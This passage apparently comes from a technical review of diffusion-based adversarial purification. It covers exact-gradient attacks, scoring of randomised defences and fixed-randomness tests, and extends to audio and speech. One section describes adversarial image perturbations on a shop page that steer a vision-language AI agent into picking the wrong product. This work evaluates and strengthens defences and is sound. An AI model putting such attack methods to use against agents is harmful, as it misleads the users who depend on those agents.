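The example also shows that a gradient can be exact and still useless. With the random numbers fixed, the sampler's output is always exactly +1 or −1, so a tiny change in the input almost never changes it. The computed gradient is therefore zero, even though the perturbation of 0.5 works. The proof excludes this case by assuming that everything varies smoothly. A one-step denoiser varies smoothly: at a noisy value of 0.42, its output changes by 0.84 for each unit of change in the input. Trained networks are also smooth, but a long sampler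 can have very abrupt transitions. This may be why Lee and Kim sometimes found shorter surrogates more effective at t* = 200.

### Errors in earlier gradient code

Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the backward pass reproduces the forward pass exactly. Kassis and colleagues found several ways earlier code could fail to do this, and measured their effects on single CIFAR-10 images.

A rounding difference had the most surprising effect. A common software library stores the current diffusion time in a different number format from the one a separate checkpointing routine would use, so the recomputed steps take place at slightly different times from the originals, and the errors accumulate. At t* = 0.03, the error in the gradient was already more than 90% of the true gradient's length, and at DiffPure's setting of 0.1 it was about 100%.

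Guided purifiers such as GDMP create another problem because the input affects the output both through the noisy image and through the guidance at each step. Earlier attacks accounted only for the effect through the noisy image. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute by default.

*MimicDiffusion*, a later defence, generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance gets no useful gradient. Its published robust accuracy was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 runs, and 2.73% when a single wrong label counted as a failure.

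For plain DiffPure, the corrected code gave much the same result as the better earlier tests. With WideResNet-28-10, ten updates and 128 noise draws per update, robust accuracy was 48.05% when the final image was purified once. Lee and Kim's surrogate had given 46.84% and *DiffAttack* 46.88%. These three results came from different ways of computing the gradient and agree to within sampling error, so a figure in the high forties is credible for this attack limit when accuracy is measured with one purification.

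### One failure or a lost vote

A randomised defence may label the same attacked image correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so its robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator scores repeated runs. Kassis and colleagues tested two scoring rules on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-70-16. The defence fails under the stricter rule if any of N runs gives a wrong label, and under the other only if the most frequent label is wrong.

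| Runs per check | DiffPure, any run wrong | DiffPure, vote wrong | GDMP, any run wrong | GDMP, vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

The attack checks for success after each of up to 100 updates and stops at the first misclassification, so "any of ten" runs can mean any of 1,000. An image that is misclassified in 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of being misclassified at least once in ten runs, and is almost certain to be in 1,000. The matching clean accuracy of 89.06% comes from a single run per image, so the drop to 17.19% includes some misclassifications that would have happened without any attack.

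This rule probably also explains why the score for one run per check, 35.16%, is about ten points below the result of Li and colleagues for the same classifier. It may explain a disagreement about voting too. Lee and Kim found that voting over several purification runs raised clean accuracy but left robust accuracy about the same, while in the table 128 votes raise robust accuracy by more than 12 points. Voting mostly removes the isolated failures that a stop-at-first-failure test counts, which returns the score to the level of a single final run.

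How a purifier should decide depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Kassis and colleagues point out that a login system can block someone after ten attempts, whereas a spammer can resend the same image indefinitely. Against the spammer, a purifier that decides on a single run will eventually fail, so it needs at least a vote over several runs.

Even with a vote, the purifier failed almost completely against a different kind of attack. Kassis and colleagues limited perceptual difference instead of l-infinity distance, and spread smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. The added noise hides these changes less well. Robust accuracy under voting was at most 3.13% for every classifier and purifier they tried. These perturbations may exceed 8/255, so the result doesn't measure accuracy within that limit, but it shows that a purifier with a good score at 8/255 can still fail against other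 barely visible changes.

### Keeping the purifier secret

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who know nothing about the purifier. On photographs of house numbers, DiffPure kept 91.49% accuracy against perturbations prepared on the classifier alone. But an attacker can guess that a purifier is present and prepare the attack on a public one. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, perturbations limited to 4/255 and prepared on one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average. The targets included simple filters, JPEG compression and diffusion purifiers, all in front of the same classifier. A test of a secret purifier should therefore include attacks prepared on a similar one.

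### Checklist for a reported robust accuracy

1. **Exact gradients.** The attack should differentiate the whole defence, including any guidance. Kassis and colleagues checked their code by comparing every recomputed image with the stored original, which should match exactly. Results from BPDA or the adjoint method alone are not enough for a diffusion purifier.
2. **Repeated draws.** The report should show that more effort no longer helps. When Li and colleagues doubled the draws from 20 to 40, or the updates from 200 to 400, the result moved by less than half a point. On one image, Kassis and colleagues found that gradients became steadier up to about 64 draws.
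3. **Steps in attack and defence.** Both numbers should appear, along with the sampler. If the attack uses a surrogate, the evaluator should try several and report the lowest score. Lee and Kim tried six against their own eight-round defence, and robust accuracy ranged from 55.82% to 62.73%. The strongest used seven calls, against 470 in the defence.
4. **Sample size.** The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for accuracy p on n images. At 40% accuracy it is 3.1 points for 256 images and 2.2 points for 512. A difference of two points between defences tested on separate samples of this size means little.
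5. **The meaning of success.** The report should state whether one wrong run or a lost vote counts as a failure, how many runs each check uses, and whether the attack stops at the first failure. Clean accuracy should follow the same rule.

### Why certified figures do not depend on the attack

Certified accuracy needs none of these checks on the attack, because randomized smoothing limits in advance how much any perturbation can change the vote.

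For example, suppose 90% of noisy copies receive the correct label at σ = 0.25. A perturbation with an l2 length of 0.25 shifts the noisy copies by one standard deviation. This can reduce the correct label's share to 61% at worst, so it keeps its majority. An attacker may make the denoiser generate the wrong class for some copies, but the 61% bound already includes those errors and holds for any network and any method of computing the gradient.

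Kassis and colleagues correctly object that such guarantees cover only small l2 perturbations and require thousands of runs per image. Their own voting scheme uses at most 128 runs per image, but so few votes can guarantee very little. At DiffPure's noise level of σ = 0.17 and 99.9% confidence, ten unanimous votes certify an l2 radius of less than 0.001, and 128 certify about 0.28. An l∞ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an l2 length of up to 1.74.

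## Measuring how much of the protection comes from randomness

Even an attacker who knows the whole defence cannot predict the noise that the purifier will draw when it processes the attacked image. Averaging gradients over many draws only partly makes up for this. To measure how much robust accuracy depends on the attacker not knowing the noise, researchers give the attacker the exact noise that the purifier will use.

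### The fixed-randomness test

One run of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 uses about 300,000 random numbers, counting the noise added at the start and during denoising. In the fixed-randomness test, the attacker prepares a perturbation using one set of these numbers, and the evaluator purifies the attacked image with the same set. This makes the purifier deterministic, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the same function the evaluator will run, without averaging over random runs.

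Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, fixed the noise draws by resetting the random number generator before each one, using a seed computed from a base seed, the image's position in the test set and the timestep. The noise therefore still varied between images and timesteps, as in normal use, but a given image received the same noise every time the attack purified it.

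The CIFAR-10 test used 1,000 images at t* = 100, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, 40 PGD updates and exact gradients. The ImageNet test used 200 images at t* = 150, with a limit of 4/255 and the BPDA approximation, because exact gradients took too much computation.

| Noise draws during the attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, one per update | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Fresh, 15 averaged per update | 59.3% | 59.0% |
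| Fixed, same as in the evaluation | 23.7% | 29.5% |

Fixing the draws hardly affected clean accuracy, which was about 86% on CIFAR-10 and 67% to 69% on ImageNet. The perturbations depended heavily on the particular draws. When Liu and Wei prepared them with one seed and tested them with another, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.4%.

The drop of 48 points on CIFAR-10 exaggerates the effect of randomness, because an attack that uses one random draw per update is weak. The stronger attacks in the previous section, which also had no access to the random draws used by the defence, left DiffPure with a robust accuracy between 40% and 50%.

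### Which draws the attacker needs to know

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same test and also gave the attacker only some of the draws. They used 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, a stochastic sampler with 100 calls, exact gradients and 20 PGD updates.

| Draws known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
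| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

An attacker who knew only the starting noise succeeded on 19 more images, which could be chance, while one who knew all the random draws succeeded on 312 more. The noise added during denoising helps determine which details the sampler generates, so knowing the starting noise alone is not enough to predict the purified image.

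A deterministic sampler adds no noise during denoising, so only the starting noise can be hidden from an attacker. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the sampler's robust accuracy was 42.19% with freshly drawn starting noise. *PurSAMERE* lists their result as 4.98% when the attacker knew the noise.

Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers resist attack mainly by hiding the most effective direction for a perturbation, and that their ability to remove a perturbation can be weak. But they regard the randomness as a real defence. When they gave an attacker 128 complete sets of random draws, one perturbation designed to work against all of them raised the classifier's error much less than a perturbation made for a single known set. They infer that no one direction is effective for every draw. The attack took only one gradient step, however, so a longer search might still find such a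 direction.

They also distinguish this use of randomness from randomized smoothing. A purifier that runs once depends on that run's random draws. If those draws are fixed, a small change to the input can sharply increase the classifier's error. Randomized smoothing avoids this by voting over thousands of draws. Its confidence level is still valid only if the defender draws the noise independently of the input, so a certifying system should keep its seed secret too.

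### A lower bound or a failure of the attack

One reading of these results is that the test gives the attacker information that a real one would lack, so it yields a lower bound on robust accuracy. Write c(δ, ξ) = 1 if the defence labels an image correctly under perturbation δ with draws ξ, and 0 if it does not. Then

average over ξ of [min over δ of c(δ, ξ)] ≤ min over δ of [average over ξ of c(δ, ξ)]

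On the left, the attacker sees the random draws and picks a perturbation to suit them, while on the right the attacker must use the same perturbation for all draws.

Hiding the purifier's random draws from an attacker can provide real protection. Suppose each set of draws makes the purifier vulnerable to exactly one of ten patterns, all equally likely, and the perturbation limit allows only one pattern at a time. An attacker who knows the draws always succeeds, while one without that knowledge succeeds 10% of the time, however good the search is.

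The other possible explanation for the gap is gradient masking. A single pattern may work for every set of draws, but with gradients that vary so much between draws that the attacker fails to find it. In that case, the purifier looks robust only because the search was poor, and a better attack would lower the fresh-draw figure to the fixed-draw one.

*PurSAMERE* takes the first view, calling the setting less practical but a reliable source of a lower bound. However, the inequality holds for the best possible attacks, but a measured figure comes from an imperfect one. The inequality also covers only one run per image, so an attacker who can keep resubmitting the image may do better than the bound implies.

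The ImageNet result illustrates the problem with imperfect attacks. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) attacked DiffPure with exact gradients, using 50 updates and 20 fresh draws per update. With a ResNet-50 classifier and a limit of 4/255, 24% of 100 images survived a single run. Liu and Wei measured 29.5% for the same type of classifier when the attacker knew every draw but had only approximate gradients. The samples are too small to rank the two figures, but together they show no sign that randomness adds protection on ImageNet.

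Liu and Wei favour the masking view. They consider the robust accuracy measured with fixed draws genuine, and attribute the rest to the mismatch between the draws in the attack and those in the evaluation. They measured this mismatch by the cosine similarity between two perturbations, which is 1 if the perturbations point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Perturbations made with different seeds had an average similarity of 0.08. Averaging gradients over 15 draws raised the perturbation's similarity with the fixed-draw one to 0.17. Liu and Wei predict that attacks with a higher similarity, perhaps from averaging many more draws, will lower robust accuracy further.

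A rough calculation suggests that averaging alone has a low ceiling. If the perturbations for different draws have equal length and an average similarity r, the mean of N of them has a similarity to the perturbation for a new draw of about

r / √(1/N + (1 − 1/N) · r)

With r = 0.082, this gives 0.22 for 15 draws and at most √r, or 0.29, for any number. The measured value may have been lower because PGD does not average finished perturbations. An attacker without the draws is therefore unlikely to find the same perturbation as one who has them.

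But an attack can succeed without closely matching the fixed-draw perturbation. Liu and Wei mixed that perturbation with random directions to produce perturbations with any chosen similarity to it. Perturbations from real attacks did more damage than these mixtures at the same similarity, so real attacks must also exploit weaknesses that different draws share.

Under stronger attacks that use fresh draws, robust accuracy should level off above the fixed-draw figure if that figure is only a lower bound, but keep falling towards it if the gap comes from masking. So far on CIFAR-10, the gap has narrowed without closing. When Liu and colleagues went from 20 updates with 10 draws each to 200 updates with 20 draws, robust accuracy fell from 47.27% to 41.02%. Du and colleagues measured 40.20% for a similar purifier, with 100 updates and 20 draws. Both results remain well above the fixed-draw results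 of 16.80% and 23.7%. In the tests of their own purifier described earlier, Li and colleagues found that doubling either the draws or the updates made almost no difference, which suggests a plateau.

Du and colleagues also found that many perturbations work across draws. When they averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 fresh runs per image, clean accuracy rose from 85.69% to 92.94%, but robust accuracy fell from 40.20% to 35.29%. The averaged answer was wrong for almost 65% of the attacked images, compared with 7% of the clean ones, so for most images the attacker had found a perturbation that still worked on new draws. This weakens Liu and colleagues' conclusion from their test with 128 sets.

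Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *DiffAttack* reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran its method and purified the resulting images again with fresh noise, accuracy was 55.49%. To explain the difference, they point to attacks that stop at the first wrong label, a problem described in the previous section.

### Whether a defence should rely on randomness

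Liu and colleagues point out that a real attacker could know the draws if they learned the seed or the initial state of the random number generator. Software that starts from a fixed default seed would be exposed. A defender can reduce the risk by using a new, unpredictable seed for every image.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that defences should avoid randomness where possible. They say that deterministic defences are easier to evaluate, and that a truly robust defence loses nothing by becoming deterministic. By that standard, the diffusion purifiers above are not truly robust, because their accuracy drops so much once the random draws are fixed and known.

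Liu and colleagues instead increased the randomness by adding a random correction to DiffPure's sampler. Robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, but clean accuracy fell by about the same amount, from 89.26% to 85.25%.

Training the diffusion model on attacked images worked better, raising robust accuracy by about four points for both samplers with fresh draws. With known draws, *PurSAMERE* reports a best result of 39.16% after training. Better removal of the perturbation can therefore be much easier to see in the fixed-randomness test than in an ordinary one.

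*PurSAMERE* proposes a deterministic purifier that uses fixed noise to search near the input for an image that the denoiser reconstructs well from noisy copies. Its reported robust accuracy of 69.08% was measured with BPDA. In tests by Du and colleagues, two diffusion purifiers had robust accuracies of 71% and 80% under BPDA, but between 40% and 46% under attacks using exact gradients. *PurSAMERE* compares its result with the 16.80% that Liu and colleagues obtained using exact gradients, so the comparison favours the new method.

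### Purified images end up further from the original

Liu and Wei found that purification leaves an attacked image farther from the clean one than it was before, whereas undoing the perturbation would bring it closer. The table gives distances to the clean CIFAR-10 image before and after purification, on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Structural similarity measures visual resemblance and equals 1 for identical images.

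| Sampler | l2 distance | Largest change to a value | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 1.08 → 3.64 | 0.031 → 0.316 | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| Stochastic, no starting noise | 1.15 → 3.08 | 0.031 → 0.270 | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| Deterministic | 1.08 → 2.81 | 0.031 → 0.242 | 0.964 → 0.869 |

An l2 distance of 3.64 means that each value typically changes by about 17 of the 255 colour levels, compared with 5 for the attack. On ImageNet, the distance grew from about 3.5 to 17.7.

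The attack causes little of this movement. When Liu and Wei replaced the attack with random noise under the same limit, the distance still grew, from 1.00 to 3.60. Purification brought images closer to the original only when the initial disturbance was large. Random noise four times as strong started at a distance of 4.02 and ended at 3.82.

Robustness also does not track how closely the purified images as a group resemble clean ones, which is the kind of similarity that DiffPure's first theorem concerns. Liu and Wei measured this similarity with FID, the distance between sets of images described earlier. When they raised the starting timestep from 20 to 150 for the sampler without starting noise, the FID rose from 0.150 to 0.201, so the purified images became less like clean ones. Robust accuracy with fixed draws still rose, from 3.5% to 43.0%.

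### The compression rate

Purification does bring the attacked image closer to the purified version of the clean image. Liu and Wei took many slightly altered copies of one image, at an average l2 distance of 1.00 from their centre, and purified them all with the same random draws. The average distance shrank to 0.24, but it grew to 3.28 when each run used fresh draws. The draws caused about 170 times as much variation as the differences between the copies.

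They define the compression rate of a perturbation η as

CR = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where f is the purifier with its draws fixed and x is the clean image. A rate of 0.25 means that a quarter of the perturbation's length survives. Averaging over random perturbations gives one number for a purifier, and measuring it takes no gradients. The table shows this average on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under the fixed-randomness test in brackets.

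| Sampler | t* = 10 | t* = 20 | t* = 50 | t* = 100 | t* = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.552 (0.1%) | 0.420 (1.0%) | 0.299 (8.6%) | 0.231 (23.7%) | 0.201 (35.3%) |
| Stochastic, no starting noise | 0.461 (0.6%) | 0.355 (3.5%) | 0.248 (18.5%) | 0.195 (34.9%) | 0.177 (43.0%) |
| Deterministic | 0.641 (0.1%) | 0.499 (0.4%) | 0.364 (2.2%) | 0.281 (10.9%) | 0.241 (15.6%) |

Robust accuracy is higher when compression is stronger, and all three samplers fall close to the same curve. Liu and Wei explain the curve by the classifier's tolerance for small perturbations. At a rate of 0.231, a perturbation of 8/255 is reduced to roughly 1.8/255 by the time it reaches the classifier, which is still enough to fool it on most images. They measured the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier on each purified image and used it to predict robust accuracy at timestep 100. In the order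 of the table, the predictions were 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, close to the measured 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%.

The method has limits, because an attacker looks for perturbations that survive denoising better than random ones do. According to Liu and Wei's analysis, denoising shrinks changes that rarely occur in natural images and largely preserves those that resemble natural variation. Their predictions also look too high on ImageNet. They predict 42.2% accuracy for a stochastic sampler, but their fixed-draw attack left only 29.5%, even with approximate gradients. The clean accuracies in the two experiments differ by five points, so the set-ups may not match exactly.

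### Preserving the class and resisting attack

Nie and colleagues compared samplers using the same diffusion model. DiffPure's stochastic sampler had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy. A deterministic sampler had a slightly higher clean accuracy of 90.79%, but its robust accuracy was only 39.86%. Nie and colleagues suggest that the deterministic sampler is more vulnerable because it introduces much less randomness.

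Most of that 31-point gap comes from the weak attack on the stochastic sampler. The table compares robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at t* = 100 under several attacks, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Stochastic | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws, AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.64% | 39.86% |
| Fresh draws, 20 updates with 10 draws each | 47.27% | 42.19% |
| Fresh draws, 200 updates with 20 draws each | 41.02% | 36.23% |
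| Known draws, 40 updates | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| Known draws, 20 updates | 16.80% | 4.98% |

With exact gradients and fresh random draws, the stochastic sampler scores about five points higher than the deterministic one. The 36.23% is for ten denoising calls, but the number of calls made little difference to the deterministic sampler. With a more recent diffusion model, Liu and colleagues found a difference of only about two points, 62.50% against 60.45%.

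The lead is larger when the attacker knows every draw, so unpredictability cannot be the whole explanation. The deterministic sampler also compresses perturbations less. A simple case shows why. Suppose that clean images vary in some direction with a Gaussian spread of standard deviation s, and the purifier adds noise of standard deviation σ. An ideal deterministic sampler has to turn noisy values with a spread of √(s² + σ²) into clean values with a spread of s, so it multiplies a perturbation by

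s / √(s² + σ²)

A stochastic sampler returns the posterior mean plus random variation. With the draws fixed, that variation is the same for every input, so only the posterior mean responds to the perturbation, which shrinks by

s² / (s² + σ²)

The stochastic sampler leaves the square of the fraction of the perturbation that the deterministic sampler leaves. If s is a third of σ, the deterministic sampler leaves 32% and the stochastic one leaves 10%.

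A deterministic sampler can preserve the class better on unattacked images and still resist attack less, because it follows the input's fine detail more closely, including any adversarial perturbation. The gain in clean accuracy, which Carlini and colleagues also found when they compared a deterministic sampler with a single call, is therefore not evidence of greater robustness.

The sampler that makes fewer errors overall depends on how often attacks occur. Liu and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 85.94% for the stochastic sampler and 88.38% for the deterministic one. Based on these figures and their results against attacks of 20 updates, the deterministic sampler does better until about a third of the inputs are attacks. A defender who mainly cares about the attacked inputs would choose the stochastic one.

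Higher clean accuracy does not always mean lower robustness. In Liu and Wei's tests, leaving out the starting noise raised the stochastic sampler's clean accuracy from 85.5% to 87.2%, and raised its robust accuracy from 23.7% to 34.9% when the attacker knew the random draws. Without the starting noise, the network receives an image with less noise than it was trained to handle at that step, which may make it smooth away more of the perturbation.

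### The missing test of one-step denoising

No published fixed-randomness test appears to include one-step denoising. Liu and colleagues used between 5 and 100 denoiser calls, and Liu and Wei used one call per timestep, with at least ten per run. It therefore seems that nobody has measured how known random draws affect a single call, or the compression rate of a single call.

Judging by the Gaussian case, an ideal one-step denoiser should shrink a perturbation exactly as much as a stochastic sampler with fixed random draws, and more than a deterministic sampler, because it returns the posterior mean. It would also invent no detail. Real images might not follow this pattern, because their classes are not Gaussian and because a blurred image may lie closer to the classifier's decision boundary, where a smaller perturbation is enough to change the label.

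The experiment would compare one-step denoising, a deterministic sampler and a stochastic sampler at the same t*, using the same diffusion model and classifier. It would measure clean accuracy, the compression rate, and robust accuracy with fixed and fresh random draws for each method. Repeating the experiment with a classifier fine-tuned on images denoised in one step would separate the effect of blur from that of the surviving perturbation.

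One-step denoising would also make it easier to test how much protection comes from randomness. The gradient is exact and passes through only one denoiser call. Averaging it over 128 noise draws therefore takes 128 calls per update, compared with 12,800 for a 100-step sampler. An evaluator could keep adding draws and updates until robust accuracy stopped falling. If it levelled off well above the accuracy measured with a fixed noise draw, that would be strong evidence that unpredictable noise gives real protection.

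## Using purification on screenshots, audio and other inputs

Most tests so far have used photographs of a single object. A purifier can redraw a dog's fur without changing the label, but altering one digit on a shop page or one consonant in a recording can change the answer. Screenshots and recordings also come in many sizes, whereas the diffusion model in a typical image purifier accepts only one size.

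### An agent that shops from a screenshot

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) put purifiers in front of an AI agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. In one task, the agent sees a shop page of 960 × 540 pixels and has to pick the requested product from five cards, each with a photo, a number, a price and a rating. The attacker changes the photo on one wrong card by up to 64/255 so that the agent picks that card. People can see a change of this size but still recognise the product. In the other task, TextVQA, the agent answers questions about photographs that contain a lot of text.

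All the purifiers used the same diffusion model, trained on 256 × 256-pixel ImageNet images. Most cut the input into overlapping tiles of that size, purified each tile and blended the results. A shop page needs about 15 tiles. The table gives noise levels as fractions of the schedule. On the linear schedule, 0.2 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.36 and 0.4 to σ ≈ 1.0 on the 0-to-1 scale. The robust accuracy figures are for 60 shop pages and assume an attacker who knows the agent's model but not the defence.

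| Defence | Noise level | Calls | Points lost, clean text | Points lost, clean shop | Robust accuracy, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-200 | 0.4 inside a mask, 0.2 outside | 200 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 88.3% |
| DC-4 | The same | 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 87.5% |
| DC-R | The same, after shrinking the input to 256 × 256 | 4 | 35.7 | 16.5 | 79.2% |
| SSNI | Estimated for each tile | 2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 56.7% |
| DiffCAP | Set by a stopping rule | 2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 30.0% |
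| Fixed level | 0.2 everywhere | 2 | not reported | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | None | 0 | not reported | 3.0 | 40.0% |

DC (Divide-and-Conquer) is a purifier that adds more noise where the agent's vision network is most active. SSNI is the sample-specific method described earlier.

Shrinking the input did by far the most damage. It roughly halves the height of a shop page and cuts its width by almost three quarters, so a letter 12 pixels tall shrinks to under 6 before the purifier adds any noise. On the text task, DC-R lost 35.7 points (95% confidence interval 29.5 to 42.0), compared with 4.0 (0.5 to 7.6) for DC-4 at full resolution.

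The number of calls mattered much less. Without voting, DC-4 lost 10.8 points on text and DC-200 lost 11.4, a difference well within sampling error. DC-4's better figure of 4.0 points came from a vote over 20 purified copies. Voting was practical with DC-4 because purifying one copy took 1.4 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, compared with 64 seconds for DC-200.

The product photos came from ImageNet, which the diffusion model was also trained on. A real shop sells things that are rare or absent in that training data, so the loss on clean pages may be larger than 3 points.

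### Masks and noise levels estimated from the page

DC and SSNI both use the input to estimate where to add noise, or how much. Neither estimate helped. Without its mask, DC-4 had 84.2% robust accuracy instead of 87.5%, a difference of 3.3 points (interval −1.7 to 9.2). On 273 further pages, the difference was 1.6 points (−0.7 to 4.0). Extending the mask over the whole page lowered clean accuracy by another 8.5 points and did not improve robustness.

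Lin and colleagues found that a fixed noise level of 0.175 matched SSNI's clean accuracy of 90.5%. Its robust accuracy was 75.0%, which was 18.3 points (8.3 to 30.0) higher than SSNI's. The noise level chosen by SSNI's estimator barely rose under attack, although the attacker had not tried to fool the estimator. On a photo with a smooth, low-frequency perturbation, it rose from 0.0785 to 0.0793. The average level over the attacked pages was 0.048, which gives σ ≈ 0.08, about a third of the 0.25 by which the attacker could change each value.

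The overall amount of noise did matter. With a fixed noise level and two calls, robust accuracy was 51.7% at 0.1, 85.0% at 0.2, 88.3% at 0.3 and 81.7% at 0.4, while the loss of accuracy on clean pages grew from 1.0 to 15.5 points. Robust accuracy rose and then fell in the same way in earlier experiments on photographs.

When Lin and colleagues purified only the product photos on the page, the agent lost about as much clean accuracy as when they purified everything. The agent relies on those photos. When the requested one was blanked out, its accuracy was 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. On the text task, an attack confined to the letters succeeded on 25 of 50 images, while the same attack on an equal area without text succeeded on 1 of 21.

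### When the attacker knows the purifier

The next table shows the results of repeating the shop test with an attacker who computes gradients through the defence. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. SSNI and DiffCAP were tested on only 20 pages, and the others on 60.

| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) |
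| Added noise of 16/255, no denoising | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) |
| DiffCAP | 25.0% (10.0–45.0) | 10.0% (0.0–25.0) |
| SSNI | 45.0% (25.0–65.0) | 30.0% (10.0–50.0) |
| Fixed level of 0.2 | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) |
| DC-4 | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) |
| DC-4 with 0.3 outside the mask | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) |

JPEG compression loses most of its protection, and plain noise does little better. The last two rows are more useful for choosing a noise level. The two versions of DC-4 look the same against an unaware attacker, but the version with more noise is 23 points ahead against an aware one. It loses only about 2 points more on clean pages.

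The figures for the diffusion purifiers are upper limits because the attack was light by the standards of the earlier sections, with 60 updates and two noise draws per update. On 20 pages, Lin and colleagues continued it to 180 updates and added a restart. That lowered the fixed level's accuracy by another 15 points (2.5 to 30.0) and DC-4's by 2.5 points, but they did not run this check on the version with more noise. More draws per update made almost no difference.

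JPEG compression can also fail against an attacker who isn't fully informed. On the text task, with perturbations limited to 8/255, compression at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy against perturbations built to survive qualities from 60 to 95. Accuracy fell to 57.1% when the set also included one perturbation built for qualities down to 10. DC-4 kept 87.6% accuracy against this larger set.

### Spoken digits

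*Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends diffusion purification to audio. Its defence, AudioPure, purifies the raw waveform with DiffWave, a 200-timestep audio diffusion model. By default, it adds noise up to timestep 3 and removes it in three reverse steps. Under DiffWave's noise schedule, the added noise has σ ≈ 0.024, about twelve times the attack limit of 0.002 per sample.

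On one-second recordings of the digits zero to nine, AudioPure had 97% clean accuracy and 84% robust accuracy after 100 PGD updates. Adversarial training had 100% clean accuracy and 71% robust accuracy. AudioPure's robust accuracy may be too high, because Wu and colleagues used the adjoint method, which had overstated DiffPure's robustness.

In AudioPure, the number of reverse steps also sets the amount of noise, so the robust accuracies below, measured after ten PGD updates, reflect the combined effect of both.

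| Attack limit | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94% | 90% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 76% | 89% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 27% | 70% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 21% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

Larger attacks need more noise, but at ten steps the noise starts to mask the speech, and accuracy is lower than at five steps for every attack size.

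The certified version uses one-step denoising and 100,000 noisy copies. It needs far heavier noise, so it loses more accuracy. Certified accuracy at radius 0 was 45% at σ = 0.5 and 27% at σ = 1.0. At radius 0.25 and σ = 0.5 it was 40%. That radius covers nearly every perturbation within the 0.002 limit, since changing all 16,000 samples of a one-second clip by 0.002 gives an l2 length of 0.253. The appendix matches σ to a timestep as if σ were a variance, which should be checked before anyone reuses the method. This makes no difference at σ = 1.0, but at 0.5 it would select too late a timestep.

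DiffPure's sampler also had to be changed to work on audio. Its update left audible noise in the output, partly because it adds more fresh noise per step than DiffWave's own sampler, and partly because its continuous schedule is a poor approximation when the model has only 200 timesteps, so Wu and colleagues went back to the discrete values. They also tried using an image-type diffusion model to purify the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. Clean accuracy was slightly higher than with the waveform version, at 99%, but robust accuracy under an l2 attack was 49%, compared with 84% for the waveform version.

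### Whole sentences and voices

A recogniser of ten digits can tolerate a good deal of distortion. Transcribing a sentence requires every sound, and Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, found a much higher price there. They used the same diffusion model on sentences of up to seven seconds. The attacker wanted the system to transcribe a chosen phrase, such as "open all doors". For the longest sentences:

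| Steps | Character accuracy, clean | Character accuracy, attacked | Attacker's phrase transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.1% | 24.7% | 94.3% |
| 1 | 74.0% | 35.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 64.8% | 40.1% | 0% |
| 5 | 47.5% | 44.4% | 0% |

Two purification steps stop the attack by the attacker's own measure of success, and Kühne and colleagues call this a complete defence. But more than half the characters in the resulting transcript are still wrong, and results on clean speech get much worse. The attack was also not designed to account for the purifier. Purification was more useful for detecting attacks. By comparing transcripts from before and after two steps, the researchers caught 94% to 98% of attacked sentences, but also flagged 19% to 24% of clean ones.

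In tests on voice cloning, *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (2024) reports that purification cut the success rate of attacks on one model from at least 99.5% to at most 2.3%. However, normal speech rapidly lost its resemblance to the speaker as the number of diffusion steps grew. The paper therefore places a detector in front of the purifier. The detector caught every attack of the kinds it was trained on, but the paper leaves other kinds for later work.

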